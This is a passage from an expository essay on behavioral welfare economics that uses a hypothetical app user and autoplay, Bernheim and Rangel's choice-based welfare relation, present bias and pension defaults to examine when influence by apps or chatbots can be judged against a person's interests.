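# Behavioral welfare economics as a standard for judging influence against a person's interests

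## How a person's interests come apart from their choices

Behavioral welfare economics studies what makes people better or worse off when their choices are inconsistent. Ordinary welfare economics judges a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose for themselves. But psychologists and economists have collected many cases in which the same person, facing the same options, chooses differently depending on how the options are presented or the time of day. These inconsistencies make it hard to evaluate a tax or a pension scheme. They also make it hard to say that an advertisement, an app or a chatbot has influenced someone against their interests, because that claim needs an account of their interests that the influence has not already shaped.

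### Why economists read interests off choices

Asking whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich invites an argument about what makes a life good. Economists instead ask which she would choose if she could have either, because they can settle that by observation. The economist Douglas Bernheim, who invented the Norma example, set out three premises behind this approach in a 2016 article: people are the best judges of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern their judgments, and they seek to benefit themselves when they choose. If these premises hold, the ranking of options that an economist infers from a person's choices, called the person's *revealed preference*, also ranks the options by how well off each would leave that person.

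Part of the appeal of deferring to people's own view of their interests is political. Thoma (2022), in *Can welfare economics avoid paternalism after the behavioural turn?*, describes an economist who recommends full-fat milk for the office fridge because everyone in the office prefers it. She doesn't impose her own standard of what is good for them. Bernheim adds that because experience is private, people know how they feel, while outsiders can only guess.

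The inference works only if the choices are consistent. The usual condition is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires, ties aside, that a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. A milk drinker who never picks skim when full-fat is available satisfies it. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that when the axiom holds, "x is preferred to y" is equivalent to the observation that the person picks x, and not y, when both are available. The economist needs no theory of the person's mental processes.

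### How the same options produce different choices

The condition fails when the milk drinker takes whatever the coffee machine pours by default, or switches to skim after a reminder to live more healthily. Economists call the default or the reminder a *frame*, or ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that can change the choice but that analysts do not treat as part of what the person chooses. Bernheim's 2008 lecture gives a deliberately meaningless example, in which a light flashes red or green before a person selects one of three objects. Suppose the person picks x after red and y after green, with both available each time. No utility function that depends on the object alone can fit both choices, because the first requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x).

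Frames outside the laboratory tend to work through inertia or inattention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite organ-donor forms, where the default alone has a large effect on registrations because changing it takes effort. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines a man who would like to diet but orders high-calorie lunches every day without knowing what is in them. A calorie label could change what he orders without changing the menu. Sunstein also imagines a woman who knows she is eligible for a tax credit and has long been planning to apply next month.

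A reversal shows that two choices conflict, but it doesn't prove that either was an error, and deciding which to discount, if either, takes further argument. Thoma argues that people form preferences by weighing considerations such as taste and health, that their underlying desires are vague, and that their surroundings may shift them from one permissible weighting to another. Bernheim likewise doubts that people have a ready-made ranking of their options; he thinks they construct one when they need to choose.

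### Ana's evening

In a hypothetical example, Ana uses an entertainment app in the evening and can stop after 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Her ranking of these options depends on the situation in which she makes it.

| Situation | Ana's ranking |
|---|---|
| Planning in the morning | 30 over 60 over 120 |
| Asked neutrally in the evening | 60 over 30 over 120 |
| In the evening, with autoplay and personalised teasers | 120 over 60 over 30 |

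Any two rows of the table together violate the Weak Axiom.

*Present bias*, an extra weight on the immediate moment, can account for the gap between the morning plan and the neutral evening answer. In the standard model, a person at date t values a stream of payoffs u as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right), \qquad 0<\beta<1,\; 0<\delta\le 1.$$

Here δ is ordinary discounting, which grows with each period of delay, and β is one extra discount on everything later than now. Collins's *Present bias* gives the weights as 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, with the steepest relative drop at the first step if β is low. Setting β to 1 gives the older exponential model. The economist Frank Schilbach explains in an MIT lecture that people in that model weigh an earlier date against a later one in the same way whether the dates are near or far off, so their plans don't change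 as the dates approach. With β below 1, the trade-off between tonight and tomorrow changes once tonight arrives.

Made-up numbers can illustrate Ana's case with two periods, tonight and tomorrow. Extending from 30 to 60 minutes gives her 4 units of enjoyment tonight and 6 units of tiredness tomorrow. Extending from 60 to 120 adds 3 units of enjoyment and 9 of tiredness. Let β be ½ and δ be 1. In the morning, both periods are in the future, so β halves both enjoyment and tiredness. The first extension is worth ½(4 − 6) = −1 and the second ½(3 − 9) = −3, so she prefers to stop at 30 minutes. In the evening, β halves only the tiredness, so the first extension is worth 4 − ½(6) = +1 and the second 3 − ½(9) = −1.5. She now wants 60 minutes, even though her tastes have not changed, but she still prefers 30 to 120 because the two extensions together are worth −0.5.

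In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the same reversal with unpleasant work. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes, most people are likely to put the work off. (With δ at 1, the formula gives this result for any β below seven-eighths.) Knowing about one's own bias doesn't always protect against it. They find that when the reward is immediate, a small bias can do severe harm only to people who foresee their later lapses, because a person who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today.

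With the numbers above, Ana declines the last hour, but either of two changes would produce the autoplay row. The teasers may lead her to videos she enjoys more, so that the last hour gives her 5 units instead of 3. Then 5 − 4.5 is positive and she stays. Or autoplay may make the present more salient and lower β to ¼. The hour is then worth 3 − ¼(9) = 0.75, and she stays. Both changes yield 120 over 60 over 30, so someone who sees only the choice cannot tell whether the app has improved her evening or weakened her regard for the next day.

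The effect on session length, at least, is realistic. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 moderate-to-heavy users in the United States for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. Half of them switched off autoplay, which starts the next episode after five seconds. The researchers compared both groups with their own previous six months, when sessions had averaged about 56 minutes and daily viewing about 50. Switching autoplay off shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes relative to the control group. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because participants knew that researchers were watching them, but it rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay.

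Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62% disagreed with a statement in favour of autoplay, although they all had it on. Netflix turns autoplay on by default, and some users may not know that they can turn it off. Participants had also already seen promotional clips for 60% of the new titles they started, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the clips caused the viewing. The experiment was small, and it measured viewing time. Participants were split on whether the convenience of autoplay was worth its effects.

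### When influence alters the evidence

An influence that can change a person's choice can also change the evidence that the revealed-preference standard uses to judge the influence, so the choice alone cannot show that it was harmless. Ana watched for 120 minutes with autoplay on when she could have watched for 30 or 60. By that standard, 120 minutes was best for her, so the features that led her to watch that long did her no harm. The same reasoning would find every successful influence harmless.

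The fact that a person has changed doesn't show harm either. Carroll and colleagues reject measuring harm as movement away from a person's initial state, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and a news recommender that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs for the better. They also report a definition by Richens and colleagues, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. This comparison is more promising, but it presupposes a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose Ana would have stopped at 60 minutes without autoplay. Her own rankings conflict on whether that would have left her better off than stopping at 120.

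A defender of revealed preference might reply that Ana never contradicted herself, because 60 minutes with autoplay and 60 minutes without it are different goods. Well-being then depends on the situation as well as the option. Bernheim finds that this keeps choices consistent but prevents them from revealing which situation is better for a person. In his example, a man splits a prize evenly with a partner to avoid guilt. The man might be happier if somebody else imposed a split that gave him everything, since he would be richer and blameless. No choice of his can reveal this, because choosing to let somebody impose the split would bring the guilt back. Similarly, Ana's choice under autoplay would show whether she prefers 120 minutes to 60 on an evening with autoplay, but not whether such an evening is better for her than one without it. Asking her to pick the settings does not help without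 further assumptions, since she would be making that choice in yet another situation.

Some economists respond by keeping choice as the standard but relying only on the consistent part of people's behavior. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Others try to correct choices for error, or instead use people's opportunities or their reports of how their lives are going as the standard.

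### Two complaints about influence

Ana might object to the app because it bypassed her judgment, or because it left her worse off. Arguments about manipulation often fail to separate these complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons for doing what he wants, so he considers charming her, making her feel guilty or exaggerating the advantages. One can object to those tactics without knowing what he wants her to do. If he wants her to see a doctor about a lump, they may leave her better off.

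El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish *process harm* from *outcome harm*. They note that honest persuasion can end badly, as when sound arguments for a healthier diet lead someone into an eating disorder. They focus on process partly because people agree about it more readily than about outcomes, which vary from person to person. Encouragement to count calories, for example, can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Agreement about process is still limited, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers as divided over how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

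In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) try to measure both process harm and outcome harm. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in which the model Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. They measured process harm by counting the model's manipulative cues, and outcome harm by recording how far participants changed their beliefs and behavior compared with people who had read static cards.

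The researchers define an outcome as harmful only if the change is detrimental to the person's self-interest, but they measure only whether the influence worked. They had a good reason not to test for harm, since inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. They call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may also have contributed to it. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success, so counting cues cannot establish harm either. The harm condition matters in law because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

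Behavioral welfare economics bears on the complaint about outcomes, but concluding that Ana would have been better off stopping earlier means setting aside a choice she made. *Means paternalism* overrides a choice to serve the person's own goals, as when a friend keeps Norma from taking a box of pears that she misremembered as bananas. *Ends paternalism* replaces those goals, as when the friend presses pears on her knowing that she likes apples better. How far behavioral findings justify either is still disputed, and Sunstein (2026) counts three camps in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*. It is also uncertain which kind applies to Ana. Cutting her off at 30 minutes is means paternalism if her morning plan expresses her goals, but closer to ends paternalism if her evening answer does.

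## Welfare as unambiguous choice

Ana stops after 30, 60 or 120 minutes depending on when she chooses and what the app is doing, so any standard based on her choices has to deal with the conflict between them. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of the choices themselves, not the preferences that produced them. They rank one option above another only where the choices agree, and accept that some comparisons have no answer.

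Bernheim objects to the search for underlying preferences because very different accounts of a person's well-being can fit the same choices. The man who splits a prize to avoid guilt is one case, and Bernheim also gives a general version, in which someone feels guilty whenever he fails to pick the most virtuous option. Let g(x) be the virtue of option x, and f(x) the good it does him apart from guilt. If he picks x from a set X, his well-being is

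$$f(x)-\alpha\left[\max_{y\in X} g(y)-g(x)\right],$$

where α is the weight of guilt. When α is very large, he always picks the most virtuous option, feels no guilt and ends up with f(x). His choices are perfectly consistent and reveal how he ranks options by virtue. But they reveal nothing about f, which is all that his well-being now depends on.

Defining welfare by choice avoids that problem, but it requires a reason to defer to choice. Bernheim offers several: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect for its own sake. The first reason is the weakest of the three when someone has arranged the conditions of choice to change the result.

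### The parts of a choice situation

The framework starts from *choice objects*, the things a person might end up with. For Ana these are evenings with 30, 60 or 120 minutes of watching. An object can also be a lottery or a path of consumption over many years. A *constraint set* X contains the objects open to the person on one occasion, given the information objectively available to her. If Ana could have stopped after 30 minutes but overlooked the button, the 30-minute evening still belongs to X.

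Bernheim and Rangel pair the constraint set X with a frame d, or *ancillary condition*, and call (X, d) a *generalized choice situation*. Ana's evening with autoplay is the pair ({30, 60, 120}, autoplay). A *choice correspondence* C lists, for every such pair, the objects the person is willing to choose. For Ana, C({30, 60, 120}, morning) contains only the 30-minute evening. The list has more than one entry when she would accept either of two objects.

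The analyst must also choose a *welfare-relevant domain*, the set of choice situations used to judge welfare. It can include every situation or exclude some as suspect. For now, it includes every situation. The framework's only assumptions about the domain and the choices in it are that every finite set of objects appears with at least one ancillary condition, and that the person is always willing to choose something. The choices don't have to be consistent.

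### Telling the frame from the object

Ana's conflict disappears if 60 minutes with autoplay and 60 minutes without it count as different goods. But if every difference in circumstances made a different good, each good would be available in only one situation, and choices would give almost no guidance about anything else.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose a test in which a planner takes over the decision from the person. A condition that concerns only the experience stays the same, so it can belong to the object of choice. If the planner must give someone a red car or a green car, he can sensibly ask which she would choose, because red means the same thing whoever chooses. A condition that concerns the act of choosing changes when the planner takes over. For example, a woman might pick x over y on Tuesday when she would have picked y over x on Monday. If the object is "x, chosen by her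 on Tuesday", the planner cannot provide it. He can provide only "x, chosen by the planner on Tuesday", and none of her choices involved that option. To learn anything from her choices, he has to treat the time of choosing as an ancillary condition and accept that they conflict. Her hunger, by contrast, would be the same if the planner ordered for her. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a state that matters to welfare, and they let the object specify what she eats in each state of hunger.

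The test separates the features of Ana's app into two kinds. Suppose a planner fixed her session at 120 minutes. If the teasers had led her to better videos, she would still be watching them, so the quality of the videos is part of the object of choice. A countdown to the next episode affects her only through her decision about when to stop, which she would no longer be making, so it is ancillary. An analyst who treats both as "the app's design" will either miss a real benefit or count a pressure as a benefit.

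Other cases are less clear, and analysts may draw the line in different places. Bernheim and Rangel accept this. Their method works wherever analysts draw the line, and it helps locate the source of the disagreement when two analysts reach different conclusions. The videos are the same in all three of Ana's situations below, so only the frame varies.

### The unambiguous choice relation

The central definition generalizes revealed preference:

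$$xP^*y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every }(X,d)\text{ in the domain with } x,y\in X.$$

P* ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the other options or the frame. When frames have no effect and choices satisfy the usual axioms, P* is the same as strict revealed preference.

To apply the definition to Ana, we check each pair of options under each frame. The first three columns of results show which option she picks from the pair.

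| Pair | Morning | Neutral evening | Autoplay evening | P* with all three frames | P* without autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 | No ranking | No ranking |
| 30 or 120 | 30 | 30 | 120 | No ranking | 30 above 120 |
| 60 or 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 | No ranking | 60 above 120 |

With all three frames in the domain, P* ranks none of the options. Ana's choices rank 120 minutes last in both the morning and neutral evening frames, but one frame in which she picks 120 is enough to remove those rankings. In general, adding situations to the domain can remove rankings from P* but can never create one. An app that gets Ana to choose 120 minutes in a single situation in the domain therefore removes any basis in P* for saying that 120 minutes is bad for her.

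A missing ranking is different from indifference. If Ana were indifferent between 30 and 120 minutes, swapping one for the other would do her no harm. When P* does not rank them, the swap may matter a good deal to her, but her choices conflict, so they don't show whether it would make her better or worse off.

### What the relation guarantees

A welfare ranking with cycles would be useless, because a planner could follow it through a series of supposed improvements and end up back at the start. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles. Suppose that x ranks above y, y above z and z above x, and that a person must choose from a constraint set containing only these three. She can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. This contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

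The proof requires the domain to include the larger set. Suppose a man who is offered two films at a time picks the comedy over the drama, the drama over the thriller, and the thriller over the comedy. These choices form a cycle. But when he is offered all three films, he picks the comedy. P* then ranks the comedy above the drama and the drama above the thriller, but does not rank the comedy against the thriller, because he has picked each when the other was available. P* is not transitive, but it still identifies the comedy as the best choice from the three.

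Bernheim and Rangel call an object a *weak individual welfare optimum* in X if no other object in X ranks above it under P*. Everything that a person chooses from X, in any situation in the domain, is a weak optimum in X, because she would never have chosen it if another object in X ranked above it. An object can also be a weak optimum in a set from which she never chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could say that taking nothing is best for him, since he chose it from the thirty, or that strawberry is best, since he chose it over each alternative when the decision was simpler. P* ranks neither option above the other, so it is consistent with both interpretations.

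P* therefore shares a weakness of plain revealed preference. An influence that works only through the frame never counts as leading a person to an inferior option, as long as the situation it creates stays in the domain. An influence that removes options is easier to fault. If the app offered only 120-minute sessions and the domain left out the autoplay choices, she would be worse off under P*, because in her remaining choices she consistently favors both shorter sessions over the 120-minute one.

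Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is the most discerning relation that never overrules a choice in the domain, meaning that no other such relation ranks more pairs. Suppose another relation ranks x above y where P* does not. Then in some situation in the domain, the person chooses y although x is available. The other relation implies that she could have done better, so it overrules her choice.

### Frames as separate selves

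Economists who study self-control sometimes treat a person as a series of selves, one for each moment, and call a change an improvement only if all the selves gain. This applies the Pareto criterion, which normally compares different people, within a single life. Bernheim and Rangel show when their relation gives the same answer. Every frame must be able to occur with every constraint set, and the person's choices within each frame d must maximize some utility function u_d. Then

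$$xP^*y \iff u_d(x)>u_d(y)\ \text{ for every frame } d.$$

To prove this, first note that if x gives more utility than y in every frame, the person never picks y when x is available, so x ranks above y under P*. Conversely, if x ranks above y under P*, she never picks y when x and y are the only options. That pair can occur in every frame, so x must give more utility in every frame. Ana's table fits these conditions if each set of options could come up in each of the three situations. Her "selves" are then the morning planner, the neutral evening viewer and the autoplay viewer, and no option is better than another for all of them. The selves are only a way of keeping track of choices, so the result does not depend on the psychological claim that several decision-makers share one brain.

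The equivalence fails for the general model of present bias, in which an extra discount β applies to everything after the present moment. There the frame is the whole sequence of steps by which a person settles on a plan, and not every sequence can go with every set of plans. Nobody can choose what to consume today through a procedure that puts off all choice until tomorrow. For this model, Bernheim and Rangel derive a condition of a different kind. Let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the payoffs from consumption in each period, measured so that consuming nothing gives zero. If every possible sequence of decisions counts, plan A ranks above plan B exactly when

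$$u_1^A+\beta\delta u_2^A+(\beta\delta)^2u_3^A+\dots \;>\; u_1^B+\beta\left(\delta u_2^B+\delta^2u_3^B+\dots\right).$$

The right-hand side is the value the person puts on plan B in the first period. The left-hand side is the value of plan A, discounted more heavily because β is applied again with each further period. The repetition reflects the worst case for A, in which she has to decide one step at a time, with tempting alternatives along the way, and discounts the rest of the plan again at each step.

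In an example with β = ½ and δ = 1, plan A gives 6, 0 and 8 over three periods and plan B gives 8, 2 and 1. In the first period she values A at 6 + ½(0 + 8) = 10 and B at 8 + ½(2 + 1) = 9.5, so she would choose A if she had to commit to a whole plan then. But the left-hand side for A is 6 + ½(0) + ¼(8) = 8, which is less than the 9.5 at which she values B. Some sequence of decisions would therefore lead her to B with A available, so P* does not rank A above B. It does not rank B above A either, because the left-hand side for B is 8 + ½(2) + ¼(1) = 9.25, which is less than the 10 at which she values A.

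### A parallel account of frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently reached a similar description of choice. In *(A, f)*, they combine a set of alternatives A with a frame f, and their *extended choice function* gives the one alternative that the person picks for each such combination. They define a frame as observable information, such as a default alternative, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's test, which depends on who is choosing, this definition relies on a view of what a rational person would consider relevant.

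Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which a single transitive relation R can summarize behavior across frames, in the sense that a person chooses x from A under some frame exactly when R ranks nothing in A above x. Ana chooses every option under some frame, both from the full set of three and from each pair, so a relation that ranks nothing summarizes her behavior. A list of what she might choose from each set would be the same as the list for someone indifferent between all three options. Salant and Rubinstein stress that such lists leave out information that economic models need. In Ana's case, the missing information is that she picks 120 minutes only when autoplay is on.

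The two approaches can also give different welfare rankings. According to Bernheim and Rangel, the welfare relation in a related paper by Rubinstein and Salant ranks x above y if the person picks x from the pair in every frame, regardless of choices from larger sets. For the man choosing a film, that relation would therefore rank the films in a cycle, but P* would not.

Both frameworks take frames as given. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, contrast them with a model that has to explain the frame as well as the choice. Taking the frame as given is a large simplification in Ana's case, because the app's designers choose the frame.

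### Turning conflict into bounds

Policy analysis often needs an amount of money as well as a ranking. The standard measure is the *compensating variation*, the payment that would exactly make up for a change such as a price rise. When a person's choices conflict, there may be no single such payment, so Bernheim and Rangel define an upper bound, CV-A, and a lower bound, CV-B. If the payment is above CV-A, whatever she chooses in the new situation ranks above whatever she chose in the old one. If it is below CV-B, the old choice ranks above the new one. Between the bounds, it is unclear from her choices whether the payment is enough.

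Suppose Ana rents films and values money and films according to y + d·v(z), where y is the money she has left, z is the number of films, and d is a frame that scales her enthusiasm. The value of d ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, depending on what she has just seen on the screen. Let v(z) be 8z − z²/4, so that an extra film is worth d(8 − z/2) dollars to her. With d at 1, she rents 10 films a month at 3 dollars each, then cuts back to 8 when the price rises to 4 dollars. She spends 2 dollars more in total and gives up two films that were together worth 7 dollars to her at d = 1, so the usual compensation would be 9 dollars.

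The bounds come from valuing the lost films at the highest and lowest values of d. The films are worth 8.40 dollars at d = 1.2 and 5.60 dollars at d = 0.8, so the bounds are 10.40 and 7.60 dollars. A payment of 11 dollars would certainly compensate her, and 7 dollars certainly would not. The conflict leaves a range of 2.80 dollars around the conventional figure.

Bernheim and Rangel show that when only the frame changes, CV-A is never below zero and CV-B is never above it, so the effect is always ambiguous. Suppose that the price stays at 3 dollars and new teasers raise d from 1 to 1.2, leading Ana to rent an eleventh film. The film is worth 3.30 dollars to her at d = 1.2, but only 2.20 at d = 0.8, so CV-A is 0.80 dollars and CV-B is −0.30. The framework cannot establish whether the teasers harmed her, but it can limit the effect to a loss of at most 80 cents or a gain of at most 30. A regulator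 may need only this kind of limit when an influence changes choices slightly.

### Default contributions to pension plans

A 401(k) is a retirement account that American employers offer. Employees can choose what share of their pay to contribute, and if they do nothing, the plan applies a default rate. Defaults strongly influence contributions, possibly because of the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention or psychological anchoring. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) used models with realistic parameters to study how the best default, the size of the welfare effects and the degree of ambiguity depend on which cause is assumed, which choices count in judging welfare, and plan features such as penalties for employees who make no active choice.

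An example, again with invented figures, shows why it matters which choices count. Suppose that changing the contribution rate takes effort worth 50 dollars today and brings an employee 80 dollars of later benefit. Let β be ½ and δ be 1. When she fills in the form, she values the later benefit at only 40 dollars, so she leaves the default alone. A week earlier, when both effort and benefit lie in the future, she would want to make the change. If both choices count, P* does not rank changing the rate against leaving it. Measured in dollars of later benefit, keeping the default costs her 30 dollars from the earlier point of view and saves her 20 from the later one. If only choices made in advance count, P* ranks changing the rate above leaving it, and the default costs her 30 dollars.

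The study's answers depend on which theory of behavior is assumed, but Bernheim and colleagues found reasonably robust justifications for setting the default either at the highest contribution rate that the employer matches or, contrary to common wisdom, at zero. A firm choosing between these very different policies would still need to settle disputed questions about why its employees stay with the default. But the result shows that some policies can be more defensible than others even when people's choices conflict.

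### Whether the relation is too coarse

The obvious objection to P* is that it leaves too much undecided. Ana's case shows this, and the problem grows when several people are involved. In the textbook model of two people trading two goods, the efficient allocations form a line. Bernheim and Rangel show that if framing affects one trader's choices, the line becomes a band, because fewer allocations are clearly worse than some alternative.

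Competitive markets also pass the test. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every choice counts, the outcome of a competitive market is efficient in a weak sense, meaning that no feasible alternative ranks above it for every consumer. Any bundle that ranks above the one a consumer chose must have been beyond his budget, or he would not have chosen as he did. An alternative that was better for everyone would therefore cost more, at market prices, than what firms produce, which contradicts the assumption that firms maximize profit. The proof assumes almost nothing about how consumers behave, and it still holds if the market also determines the frames. A market can therefore be efficient in this sense even if sellers interfere with their customers' judgment.

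The problem can become severe with present bias. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and δ is 1. In the harsher valuation, which applies β again every day, a benefit 30 days away keeps about 21% of its weight, and a benefit a year away keeps less than one hundred-millionth. Looking ahead from the first day, the person would give both 95%. Almost no sacrifice now for a distant benefit could rank above spending the money today. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short periods and a β noticeably below 1, the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

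They reply to the charge of coarseness that any relation ranking more pairs must overrule some choice in the domain. A critic who wants more rankings therefore has to identify which choices to disregard and defend that decision, but this reply doesn't help anyone who needs an answer about Ana.

Bernheim and Rangel also reply that the relation becomes precise as the anomalies shrink. Suppose a person's choices, in every situation in the domain, get closer and closer to those that would maximize one continuous utility function. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under mild technical conditions, the options P* ranks above and below any given option converge on those the utility function ranks above and below it. The two bounds on compensation also converge on the single standard figure. In the film example, narrowing the range of d to between 0.99 and 1.01 brings the bounds to 9.07 and 8.93 dollars.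 Economists had long assumed that ordinary welfare analysis is roughly right when people are nearly consistent. Earlier work could not prove this, as the theorem does, because it had no correct standard for inconsistent people to compare with the ordinary one.

The condition in the theorem covers every situation in the domain, so a single rare frame with a large effect means the anomalies are not small, even if a thousand other frames have trivial effects. The reply is therefore persuasive for incidental frames, such as the order of items on a list, whose effects may well be slight. It offers little help when a designer tries many frames and keeps the one that changes behavior most. Autoplay and teasers double Ana's evening session from 60 to 120 minutes, and P* ranks neither length above the other. Bernheim and Rangel warn that in a domain containing every conceivable situation, inconsistency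 might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but this requires a way to recognize manipulation without already knowing what is good for her.

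## Which choices count, and how manipulated ones are excluded

As long as Ana's autoplay choices belong to the welfare-relevant domain, an analyst cannot use Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* to show that autoplay led her to a worse evening. To fault the app, the analyst has to remove those choices from the domain, which is called *pruning*. Then 120 minutes ranks last, although 30 and 60 remain unranked relative to each other. The case against the app is therefore no stronger than the reasons for pruning those choices.

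Some kinds of influence are easier to judge than autoplay, such as removing the short sessions from the menu. If an app labels a 120-minute program as a 60-minute one, the analyst still has to prune the resulting choice, but can establish that the label is false without knowing what is good for Ana. Autoplay is harder to judge because it neither removes an option nor misstates one.

### The circularity

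Discarding the autoplay choices because autoplay manipulated Ana would be circular if manipulation means influence that leaves people worse off, and "worse off" is judged by the choices they make when nobody manipulates them. The analyst would have to know which of Ana's choices were unmanipulated before deciding whether autoplay manipulated her.

Ana's case shows that the two definitions, even taken together, don't determine a single answer. A way of pruning is *self-consistent* if, in every frame it discards, the session she picked from the full menu ranks below some other session according to the remaining choices. There are seven ways to prune her three frames and keep at least one.

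| Frames discarded | Ranking from the remaining choices | Was her pick inferior in every discarded frame? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No ranking | Nothing to check |
| Autoplay | 30 and 60 above 120 | Yes |
| Morning | 60 above 30 | Yes |
| Neutral evening | No ranking | No |
| Morning and neutral evening | 120 over 60 over 30 | Yes |
| Morning and autoplay | 60 over 30 over 120 | Yes |
| Neutral evening and autoplay | 30 over 60 over 120 | Yes |

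Six of the seven are self-consistent. An analyst who starts out suspecting the app will find that suspicion confirmed, but a company that discards everything except the autoplay choices will also find its own view confirmed. The company could argue that Ana hasn't seen the videos when she plans in the morning, and that a bare question in the evening leaves out how much she would enjoy them. On that view, stopping her at 60 minutes makes her worse off.

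Defining manipulation by its process would avoid the circularity. An analyst could then exclude any choice obtained through guilt or charm, regardless of the outcome. But if Irving makes Tonya feel guilty until she sees a doctor, her visit may be a better guide to her interests than her earlier refusals. A process test therefore also needs an argument that the process made the choice a poor guide to the person's interests.

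### Misperceived options and mistakes

The main reason Bernheim and Rangel give for excluding a choice situation is that the person misperceived her options, believing they were Y when they were X. This can happen because she attended to only a few of the options, forgot a relevant fact, forecast the consequences badly, or learned more slowly from experience than the information allowed.

Evidence of misperception can come from outside the choices. In one of their examples, a man picks x when someone describes two options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. The choices alone give no reason to favor either one. If the room was dark, or the man is blind, the choice of x is the better guide. This evidence only helps decide which choice to count, and the judgment that x is better for him still rests on his having chosen it.

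Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to addiction. Citing neuroscience, they argue that one system in the brain learns how well cues predict rewards, and that repeated use of an addictive substance makes this system malfunction around cues associated with the substance. Because choices made near those cues would then rest on badly processed information, Bernheim and Rangel would rely on choices made elsewhere, such as advance commitments. Simpler evidence may often be enough, such as a person saying that she misunderstood the terms or a short test showing that she didn't know them. If there is no hard evidence against a situation but reasonable people would doubt it, Bernheim and Rangel would label it provisionally suspect and report how the results change when choices made in it are included again.

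This lets them define a *mistake* as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in situations that are not suspect. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps into the road after looking only to the left, although he knows that traffic comes from the right. He wasn't attending to the traffic, and when he does attend to it, he doesn't step in front of cars. He misunderstood his options but chose sensibly given what he took them to be.

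Ana's 120 minutes contradict her morning plan, but to call them a mistake, the analyst also needs evidence that she misperceived something. She may not have known she could turn autoplay off, or she may have lost track of time and thought she had been watching for an hour. If she knew how late it was and how tired she would be, she misperceived nothing, and her choice stays in the domain. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote that impairments which stop people from carrying out a desired course of action might also be relevant. That could cover temptation, but to apply it to Ana, the analyst would have to know which course she desired, and her choices differ across the three frames.

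The earlier result about markets assumed that every choice counts. Once analysts prune some choices, even a perfectly competitive market can be inefficient, which Bernheim and Rangel describe as a new class of market failure. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as may happen with severe dementia or in early childhood, Bernheim and Rangel would substitute the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. This is openly paternalistic, and it requires a judgment about who counts as similar.

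### Choices about choices

Asking Ana which of her choices should count seems to avoid imposing anyone else's judgment. In the morning, she might disable autoplay. Economists call this a *meta-choice*, a choice between two ways of choosing.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that meta-choices, or choices between choices, cannot settle the conflict. Suppose a person would choose x at the moment of consumption but y a day before. She would have to choose between those two choices at least a day ahead, when the reward is still distant. The dispute is about whether distant or immediate choices are the better guide, so another distant choice cannot resolve it impartially.

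They also argue more generally that a meta-choice is just one more choice situation, so adding it to the domain cannot create any rankings. It helps only if the analyst also discards the choice it overrules, which means giving the meta-choice higher authority. To justify that authority by choice, the analyst would need a further choice between the meta-choice and the original, and then another above that. This series has no natural end, and it may not converge, since the choices at each level could contradict those at the level below.

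Bernheim considers stopping the regress by assuming that, at a high enough level, it no longer matters to people that they are the ones choosing. This assumption excludes the ordinary possibility that well-being depends on both what a person gets and what she could have had. Someone who feels guilty about passing over the most virtuous option will feel guilty at any level where that option was available. He also considers treating the planner's decision as if the person had made it herself at that moment. Ana's limit would then be 30 minutes if the planner set it in the morning and 60 if the planner set it in the evening, even if she never learned when it was set. Bernheim finds it peculiar that the planner's timing should matter.

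The regress argument shows only that Ana's decision to disable autoplay doesn't gain authority just by being a choice about choices. The decision can still count as evidence, and it could deserve more weight if there were separate evidence that she understood her evenings better when she was adjusting the settings.

### Coherence, simplicity and frequency

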